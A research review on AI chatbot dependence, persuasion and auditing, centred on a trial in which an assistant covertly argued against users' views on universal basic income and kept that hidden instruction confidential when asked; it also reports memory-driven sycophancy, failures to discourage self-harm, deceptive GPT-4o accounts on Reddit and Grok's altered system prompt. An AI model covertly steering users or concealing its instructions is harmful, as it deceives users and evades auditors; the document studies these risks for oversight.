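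Estimates of how many people are dependent vary widely, partly because studies use different scales and criteria and so do not all measure the same condition. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17 per cent were dependent at first and 24 per cent a semester later, and a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe in which 33 per cent showed addictive patterns. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites an estimate that over 76 per cent of regular users had mild to moderate problematic use.

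The scales also differ in what they leave out. Tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect, is a standard sign of addiction. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* explains that the developers of the Generative AI Dependency Scale dropped it. There is a good case for doing so, since people may use an assistant more only because they have found more uses for it. But a scale without tolerance measures something different from addiction in the usual sense. The eight-question scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off, so researchers can use it to compare groups but not to determine whether a particular person is dependent.

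In a survey of young adults by Milton and colleagues, people who considered themselves dependent on chatbots still scored low on these scales, so the questions may focus on the wrong kind of dependence. On a statement about being emotionally dependent on chatbots, the typical answer was the lowest possible in both the dependent and the non-dependent group. Only five of the 74 people who called themselves dependent said they used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. Some respondents felt that their own abilities were fading, which a scale modelled on emotional attachment would largely miss. One programmer said that their coding skills had begun to "atrophy" from reviewing code instead of writing it.

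The scales did detect some differences, however. People who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly that they needed chatbots to be available, became absorbed in using them and felt uneasy without them. Such answers mostly correlated with self-described dependence at between 0.4 and 0.5. The questionnaires may therefore be more useful for comparing people, or for tracking change in one person, than for identifying who has a problem. This limitation matters less for a randomized trial, which compares group averages, than it would for a doctor diagnosing a patient.

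Better scales alone would not settle the causal question. In the scoping review on mental health harms, 19 of the 36 studies of dependence were correlational, and the review describes their measures as insufficiently validated and the field as having too few experiments. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan also warns that studies often discuss trust, reliance, attachment and dependence together, although these are different processes. The separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured is closest to attachment. They acknowledge that severe dependency means continuing use despite harm, which they did not find. They think it more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities.

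Researchers could also test for dependence by asking people to stop using assistants. In Zhao and colleagues' two-week group, 263 people completed the final survey, and 214 of them had avoided AI assistants throughout, as far as the researchers could tell. Most of these daily users could evidently manage without one for two weeks when they were paid to. Future trials could record who turns the offer down and how much money would change their minds.

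## The case that ordinary assistant use moves beliefs very little

A person can become attached to an assistant without changing their opinions about anything else. Some political scientists think ordinary use changes those opinions very little. They accept that an assistant can be very persuasive when it tries to change someone's mind on a political issue and has the person's full attention. But they argue that this seldom happens when people use assistants for their own purposes, and that a passing remark in a conversation about something else has little effect.

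### What a single conversation can do

The case for this view has to account for strong results from experiments with single conversations. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and that the reduction was still present two months later. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers this effect far larger than that of earlier attempts to change such beliefs.

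Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Belief moved in the direction the model argued, and the models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. However, a later correction undid the increase in belief, and telling the models to provide only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

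Chatbots also shift preferences between politicians, though by less. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). When the same team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence.

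*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. The average effect was around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a single written message, as Simon notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better prompts by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

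*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. In conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policies by 8.3 points more than a control conversation did. AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity, but it had no detectable effect on what they did with another £1 about four and a half months later.

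About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions lasted, which is a lot for one short conversation. The rest faded, so an assistant would probably have to return to a subject to keep most of its influence.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant to study what happens when people use one for their own purposes. It worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone version, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5.

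The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They asked people who already used another assistant to bring over a file of their preferences. For four weeks they paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, so that everyone would be used to the assistant before the experiment began.

In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment that everyone would receive whether or not they worked. It was supposed to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject arose naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without the instruction. The remaining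 632 also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income as their topic to give persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it as a response to the job losses their products cause.

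The table shows how far each approach moved people towards the side the chatbot argued, and how the two approaches differed.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same change on a 5-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
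| Median length of the sentences naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect was about the size of a campaign advertisement's effect on how people view a candidate. It only just reached statistical significance on a test for movement in one direction, and the plausible range runs from zero to 0.07 SD. The evidence for any effect is fairly thin. The upper end of the range is more useful because it makes a large average effect very unlikely.

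Dropout is a much smaller concern than in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. About 81 per cent of each group completed the final survey, and those who did had similar characteristics across the groups.

### Why the covert argument had so little effect

One explanation is that people rarely encountered the argument. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. In September, to create more openings for the topic, they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 40 per cent of the covert group had still never seen UBI mentioned. The group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, and the assistant raised UBI in about 3.4 per cent of them, or roughly two per person over eight weeks.

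Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.7 per cent for the war in Iran, 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. A company trying to influence opinion on one of these more prominent issues might therefore have had even fewer chances to do so.

Velez and colleagues could estimate how much of the result was due to low exposure. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. (Some mentions of UBI did not argue that side.) If the instruction affected only people who met such an argument, its effect on them was:

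effect on those exposed = effect on the whole group / increase in exposure = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is the same adjustment that Allcott and colleagues made for people who kept logging in to Facebook. It doubles the effect to 0.07 SD, which is still only about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. Low exposure therefore explains a twofold difference between the two approaches, but not the remaining fivefold difference.

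The weakness of the message probably explains much of the rest. The covert remarks were one or two sentences long, about a quarter the length of the overt ones, and they interrupted a conversation about something else. When the assistant argued against UBI, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first. The covert remarks also had room for very few facts, and the single-conversation experiments suggest that a large volume of facts is what persuades people. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

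Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect straight afterwards, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among the 24 per cent of people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the exposure-adjusted effect was 0.14 SD. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as a causal estimate, because people's own use of the assistant determined who was in the subgroup.

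A pilot on the same platform also suggests that the effects of persuasion fade. In July the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which covertly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The covert argument moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, so hidden persuasion can evidently work when the user devotes a conversation to the subject. But the effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable.

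The tenfold difference in the main results is therefore partly due to comparing fresh effects with faded ones. If the effect of the overt conversation about UBI faded as much as the effects in the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.05 SD would remain after several months. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have allowed a fairer comparison, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

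#### Did repeated remarks add up?

If the effects of repeated exposure add up, attitudes in the covert group should have moved further as the weeks passed. The researchers asked one question about UBI in each of seven weekly surveys and found no significant difference between the groups in any of them. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. People whose earlier conversations suggested that UBI would come up more often saw more arguments, an average of 1.87 compared with 0.78 for those for whom it was expected to come up least, but they were no more persuaded.

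The trial's weekly estimates count against rapid accumulation, but they can't rule out slow accumulation. Each had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, so a gradual rise from zero to 0.034 would have looked much the same as no change. The trial also involved very little repetition. Even the people with the most expected openings met fewer than two arguments in eight weeks, so the trial can't show what would happen to someone who met the same argument every day.

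### How often people discuss politics with an assistant

Velez and colleagues think their result would hold for other political subjects, because people rarely bring politics to an assistant. Anthropic's records for Claude support them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in September:

| Type of conversation | Share of all conversations |
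|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |

The last figure amounts to about 25 conversations in the whole sample. At the September rate, someone who had eight conversations a week, like the participants in the covert group, would discuss an election about twice a year. These are a company's figures about its own product, but Velez and colleagues found a similar rate on their platform, where about 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

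The share of conversations about elections rises sharply when an election is near. On Election Day, more than 5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people, because someone who asks a chatbot ten questions about recipes and one about a manifesto counts as a political user but has mostly non-political conversations. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in the UK in which as many as 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of all eligible voters, had used one to look for political information in the week before the 2024 general election. For an auditor interested in influence,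 the share of conversations matters less than the number of people and how often each returns to the subject.

If people who ask a chatbot would otherwise search the web, as this study's title suggests, the chatbot may also make little difference to what they know.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group partly noticed that something was wrong. They were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased (0.12 SD) or was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). These differences were small, at less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, but the hidden instruction changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of UBI. The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages.

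Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing users if it tried to persuade them more forcefully. That seems right commercially, but noticing persuasion doesn't necessarily protect people from it. The overt conversation changed participants' views far more, even though they could see what the chatbot was doing. Why people are suspicious may matter more than whether they notice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

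### Influence that the trial could not detect

Some of the trial's features probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarized issues, and they paid participants to have more conversations than they might otherwise have had. Others made it harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which ordinary users of a covertly biased assistant would not know.

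A more basic limitation is that every participant used an assistant, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The trial would therefore have missed any effect that unmodified DeepSeek or Claude might have on people's opinions, for example by consistently favouring some sources over others. It provides strong evidence about covert persuasion on one subject, but only indirect evidence about the influence of an assistant not told to persuade.

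The assistant also argued against people's existing beliefs, whereas a sycophantic assistant supports them. People may accept arguments for their own views more readily, and may not experience them as persuasion. The resulting change would often be in how certain they are, which the questions about UBI did not measure separately.

The assistant had few openings to bring up UBI, which greatly limited its effect on users' views, but this limit does not apply to subjects that users raise themselves. For example, a man might ask an assistant every evening whether his colleagues are trying to push him out. Because he has asked for its opinion, the assistant doesn't need to find an opening, and it can respond at length with details from his own life. He might have 50 such conversations in the time it took the average participant in the covert group to see UBI mentioned twice. Neither this trial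 nor the experiments on policy attitudes tested people's beliefs about themselves or about people they know.

### Whether memory makes an assistant more persuasive

Experiments so far offer limited support for the common worry that an assistant which remembers its users will learn how to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalizing arguments to people's characteristics or existing views had only a small effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, these experiments adapted arguments to facts about a stranger, which is different from remembering months of conversation.

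*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing memory. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and habits. For the third, it received neither and started afresh each day.

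Over the five days, people's ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and of how close they felt to it, changed mainly because of repeated use and less because of personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed, and these effects differed depending on whether it was based on remembered conversations or a questionnaire profile. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues also found that access to earlier chats did not make the model more appealing but made people more likely to see it as a friend.

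The finding about repeated use is interesting because a single-session experiment could not have produced it. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the change over five days could partly reflect people getting used to the chatbot or to answering the same questions. The researchers also aimed for about 1,140 participants to detect differences of 0.3 SD between groups, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on views of UBI. And the study was not about political beliefs.

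Velez and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether familiarity makes an assistant more persuasive. Average trust in their assistant rose slightly during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert argument moved people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 SD and people who did not by 0.021 SD. These results are consistent with familiarity increasing persuasion, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

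### Why laboratory persuasion is hard to find elsewhere

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli looked for effects of AI on elections after the midterms and found almost none, even though AI may be able to beat champion debaters. Some campaigns had used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, and in one of these campaigns, only 1.7 per cent of the people contacted replied. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three people in every thousand contacted.

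Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He argues that AI-generated advertising can't have worked, because Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of it and the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and evidence about advertisements may not apply to conversations. A polling error of that size would also hide an effect of one percentage point, like the covert effect on support for UBI payments.

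Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it won over with AI, compared with $100 by traditional means. That saving is useful but not revolutionary. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, similarly predicted in The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with chatbots meant to persuade them outside experiments.

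Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, agrees that AI has had little visible effect so far, but suspects that ethical experiments understate what it can do. OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's arguments with ones people had posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, and these reached the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. The accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. This shows that AI persuasion can work outside a laboratory, though the people persuaded had chosen to visit a forum devoted to changing minds.

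Most of this debate is about campaigns trying to reach strangers, whereas an assistant's users start the conversation and often want its advice. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, who are the hardest to persuade. This is plausible for a presidential election but less so for a contest that few people have heard of. Anthropic found that users asked Claude for help with the choice itself much more often in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Lin and colleagues' largest effect was also on a ballot measure, and Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. An assistant may therefore have its greatest influence on votes where people know little and ask it directly, a situation that the covert remarks about UBI did not reproduce.

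## Whether simulated users can reveal influence on real ones

Velez and colleagues needed thousands of paid volunteers and three months to test one hidden instruction on one subject. Companies can replace a model in less time. Researchers also cannot ethically give someone a chatbot that encourages delusions to measure the harm. Simulated users avoid both problems. They can show how an assistant's answers change as it learns about a user, but it is much less clear whether they can show how the user changes.

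### How the audit would run

The auditor first writes personas, short biographies with a job, a family, opinions and habits of speech. A language model playing a persona also needs instructions not to write like an assistant. The prompt in *MemAudit* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, tells the model not to begin every turn with thanks and not to write polished sentences if the person wouldn't. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts to make their style and worries realistic.

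Each persona has a twin that differs in one trait, such as political views or living alone. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison in short conversations. A model plays a distressed person for 16 turns, once with a delusional belief and once with the same distress but no delusion. Any difference in the chatbot's replies should then come from the delusion or from chance.

Each persona has its own account, with memory switched on, and talks to the assistant over many sessions. The auditor can script the messages or have a model generate them. A script keeps the accounts comparable, because they send the same words except where they reveal the trait, but it cannot adapt to the assistant's replies. Generated messages can adapt, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) argues that they let auditors explore more of the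 conditions to which a platform adapts. However, two generated conversations soon diverge, and the assistant may then be responding to something other than the trait. One compromise is to script the messages that reveal the trait and generate the rest.

Auditors send the same probe questions from both accounts at fixed intervals. A good answer should not depend on the trait. The sycophancy questions in *PersistBench* (2026), for example, never ask for an answer from the user's point of view, although the stored memories contain very strong opinions. If the answer echoes those opinions, the assistant has used them without being asked to. Probes also become part of an account's history, so auditors have to send them from both accounts on the same dates.

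The auditor then repeats everything to measure random variation, using new accounts because wiped ones may still hold personal details. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and all five still revealed some personal details after the researchers had deleted everything. The list of memories shown to users also contained about 20 per cent fewer details than the products had stored, so an auditor cannot rely on it to check whether a product has stored a persona's details. Jarin and colleagues instead gave their personas unusual details that a model would be unlikely to guess, and questioned the assistants about them later.

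Their audit took about 400 hours to run some 3,800 sessions, or a little over six minutes each. At that rate, simulating a year of ten conversations a week would take about 55 hours per account, and five runs of a pair of accounts would take about 550 hours. Several accounts can run at once, unless the company blocks them as bots.

### Testing the product that people use

Auditors can save time by having software query a model through its API, but the results may not apply to the ordinary chat website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 56 conversations of 20 turns. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the website, using versions OpenAI described as equivalent. GPT-4o behaved badly almost twice as often through the API as on the website, where it was 40 times as likely to refer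 the user to outside help. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website, so auditors cannot apply the same correction to every model's API results.

The API results for GPT-5 also reversed within two months. A test in August 2025 found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the opposite, using the same prompts and an endpoint with the same name. Paired accounts therefore need to run at the same time.

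Personas need checking against real users as well. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste set questions into their own accounts. When the researchers asked for company recommendations through the API, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of answers, compared with only 35 per cent for real users. They then tried three kinds of sock puppet, and giving the model a written profile of a user produced the most varied recommendations, sometimes more varied than those in real accounts. An auditor could use such data to adjust the personas until their answers vary about as much as real users' do.

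### An example with two accounts

Imagine an audit of whether an assistant encourages distrust of doctors in people who already distrust them. Both personas are 45-year-old bookkeepers with high blood pressure. Over three months they send the same 120 messages about invoices, recipes and sleep, except that in ten of them one woman mentions that her doctor dismisses her and the other that her doctor listens. At the start and end, both ask how far people should trust official advice on blood pressure tablets. The auditor also puts the question to a brand-new account each time. Graders who don't know which account an answer came from score it from 0 (encourages trust) to 10 (encourages distrust). These are invented averages from five runs:

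| Account | Start | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor dismisses her | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Doctor listens | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| New account, no history | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The score for new accounts rose by half a point, which suggests that the company changed the model. An auditor with only the first account might attribute its 2-point rise to the assistant's memory. The effect of the trait is the gap between the pair at the end, 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5 points.

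Chance could also produce a gap. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of s, and there are n runs of each persona, the margin of error is roughly:

margin = 2 × s × √(2/n)

With s = 1 and five runs, the margin is about 1.3 points, so a gap of 1.5 points is probably real. With two runs, the margin is 2 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

Grading also adds uncertainty. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. Auditors should therefore test their graders on a sample of answers before running a year of conversations.

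### Whether assistants become more agreeable over time

The best evidence that conversation history makes assistants more sycophantic comes from real users' conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. They then gave several models either a student's conversation or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on personal disputes that people had posted on Reddit. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

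Memory profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so the increase is not inevitable. Some models became more agreeable even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the student, with an increase of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. An audit therefore needs a comparison account with an equally long but neutral history. Otherwise, auditors may mistake the effect of a long conversation for the effect of having information about the user.

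The models also slanted political explanations towards a student's views, but only when they could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. An auditor who finds no slant should first check whether the assistant had inferred the persona's politics, since the persona may not have conveyed them, as with the TikTok puppets that failed to acquire a political profile.

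#### A benchmark of changing beliefs

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models on much longer histories. The benchmark contains 68,160 sessions from 2,400 simulated users, with 10 to 50 sessions each. People wrote 40 per cent of the histories and a language model generated the rest. Human annotators scored each user's beliefs after every session on several scales from −1 to +1. The models read the sessions and estimated the same scores. The table gives the results for two of the seven models when they could also look up earlier sessions.

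| Measure | What it is meant to capture | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Revision Accuracy | Following a user who changes their mind because of new evidence | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Drift Coherence Score | Keeping the estimate steady when there is no new evidence | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Contradiction Resolution Rate | Noticing and reconciling a user's contradictory statements | 0.81 | 0.76 |
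| Evidence Sensitivity Index | Changing the estimate more often with new evidence than without it | +0.42 | +0.63 |

To calculate revision accuracy, the researchers divide the model's error by the size of the user's change and subtract the result from 1. If a user moves from −0.2 to 0.4 and the model estimates 0.3, its revision accuracy is 1 − 0.1/0.6, or about 0.83. To calculate the sensitivity index, they take the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moves by more than 0.15. They then subtract the same share for sessions where the user has no new evidence but the conversation might nudge them.

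Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off, since those that follow real changes well, such as GPT-4o, are also more prone to drift. But the published formula for drift does not support this:

drift score = 1 − average similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's belief

The formula applies to sessions in which the user's belief should stay the same. If the belief does stay the same, the similarity is zero and the model gets a perfect 1, no matter how far its estimate has moved. If the annotators recorded a small change, a model that correctly followed it would lose points. Models that are good at following users could score badly on drift for that reason alone.

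The sensitivity index does not have this flaw, but it doesn't measure influence either. The users' beliefs were fixed in advance, so the tested models could not change them. The benchmark tests whether an assistant keeps an accurate picture of its user, which matters for memory features. The researchers' claim that it shows models already reinforcing users' beliefs goes beyond their evidence, and the models they tested are now about two years old.

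### Simulated and replayed users in distress

Simulated users are most useful where experiments on people would be dangerous. On the ChatGPT website, Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much bad behaviour from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still flattered the simulated user nearly once per turn. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but a test of single replies would have missed a difference in timing. GPT-4o mostly suggested it near the start of the conversation, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on, which is probably safer for someone whose condition is getting worse.

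Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave newer models the conversation up to a chosen message, recorded the next reply, and returned to the original transcript for the next test. Longer histories made the replies worse. When the history was 350 messages longer, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Part of the general effect of length remained after the researchers accounted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

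Moore and colleagues' replay figures may also understate how some deployed products behave. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and 86 per cent of the originals showed the delusion-related behaviours under test. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, the figure was 50 per cent. They had picked these passages because the original replies were harmful, so some improvement was likely by chance. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which may have made the original product worse. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

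### Comparing 100 models

Auditors can also track how an assistant's manner changes between versions. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They had GPT-4.1 score every reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, the trait they varied in their month-long trial. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 1.21.

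These were single replies without any memory, so they don't show how the models behave after months with one person. But the researchers scored the five versions from the trial on the same scale, so they could place each model near a level of warmth whose effect on people they had measured. Most audits of output cannot do this. In a separate check, making their model warmer also made it more sycophantic, so a rising score may reflect increases in both warmth and sycophancy.

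### A simulated user's beliefs are not a person's

All these tests score what the assistant writes. A simulated user's answers about what it believes after a year of conversations may not show how a real person would change, because they are predictions of text. A language model playing a lonely man has no real friends to neglect or reputation to protect, and it may give way to an argument because its training favours agreement. Simulated users can also behave implausibly. In one conversation in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user apparently kept chatting to GPT-5 while it reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital.

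Direct comparisons with people support the objection. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked language models to judge replies from an online forum where people confirm which replies changed their minds. The models' agreement with people was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People responded more to new content and assertive language, while the models favoured replies that stuck to the topic and were neatly formatted. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which is a serious weakness in a test of emotional dependence.

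Better simulations are possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how simulated and real people's beliefs change during persuasive conversations. Ordinary language models scored 64 for resemblance to people, against 80 for a human reference. A simulated user with a separate mathematical record of its beliefs, updated after each message, scored 81. This is promising for predicting how a conversation will go, but it isn't evidence that the simulation would work over a year of someone's life, when they also sleep, forget and talk to other people.

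A realistic simulation would also need to reproduce influence in both directions between the user and the chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real chat logs and found that a statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. A simulated user that gives way too easily will make this feedback loop run too fast, while one that is too stubborn will prevent it from forming.

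### Detecting an altered assistant

Defenders of simulated audits can accept all this. An assistant can influence people only through its output, so if a company changes the assistant to favour one side, the change should be visible in its answers. An auditor can look for that within hours, without waiting for anyone's beliefs to change.

For example, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours on 14 May 2025 bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The questions ranged from baseball to sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's standing instructions, which it said had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. The company promised to publish those instructions, tighten its reviews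 and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

An auditor who sent Grok the same 50 everyday questions every hour would probably have caught the change almost immediately, but ordinary users noticed it within hours, so the audit would have added little. The hidden instruction used by Velez and colleagues would be harder to detect this way. In simulated exchanges, their default model kept the instruction confidential when asked, and in the trial the model argued against whichever view the user held. If an auditor averaged the answers given to supporters and opponents, the two slants could cancel out.

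Two personas, one for universal basic income and one against it, would expose the pattern, because the assistant would argue against each one's view. A sycophantic assistant would also treat them differently, but by agreeing with both. The choice of questions also matters, because the assistant raised basic income so rarely that 100 ordinary questions would produce only three or four mentions, which an auditor could easily overlook. Questions about jobs and taxes would work better, but only an auditor who already suspected an economic slant would know to concentrate on them.

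### Replaying real conversations

Output audits can also predict influence if people who receive more slanted replies change more. Velez and colleagues tested this in their trial of covert persuasion. They replayed the first four turns of each participant's conversations from the four weeks before the trial, this time under the hidden instruction, and counted how often the assistant argued its assigned side. Participants never saw these replies. The researchers used the counts only to predict who would encounter more arguments once the trial began.

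The replay predicted exposure but not persuasion. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. For each standard deviation increase in predicted exposure, the effect on attitudes changed by −0.003 SD, with a plausible range from −0.045 to 0.038.

This is the most direct evidence so far that measuring an assistant's output is different from measuring its influence, but the second half of the result is weak. The trial moved attitudes by only 0.034 SD overall. If persuasion had risen in proportion to the number of arguments, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, too little for the trial to detect. The result rules out a strong link between exposure and persuasion at these low doses, but not a proportional one.

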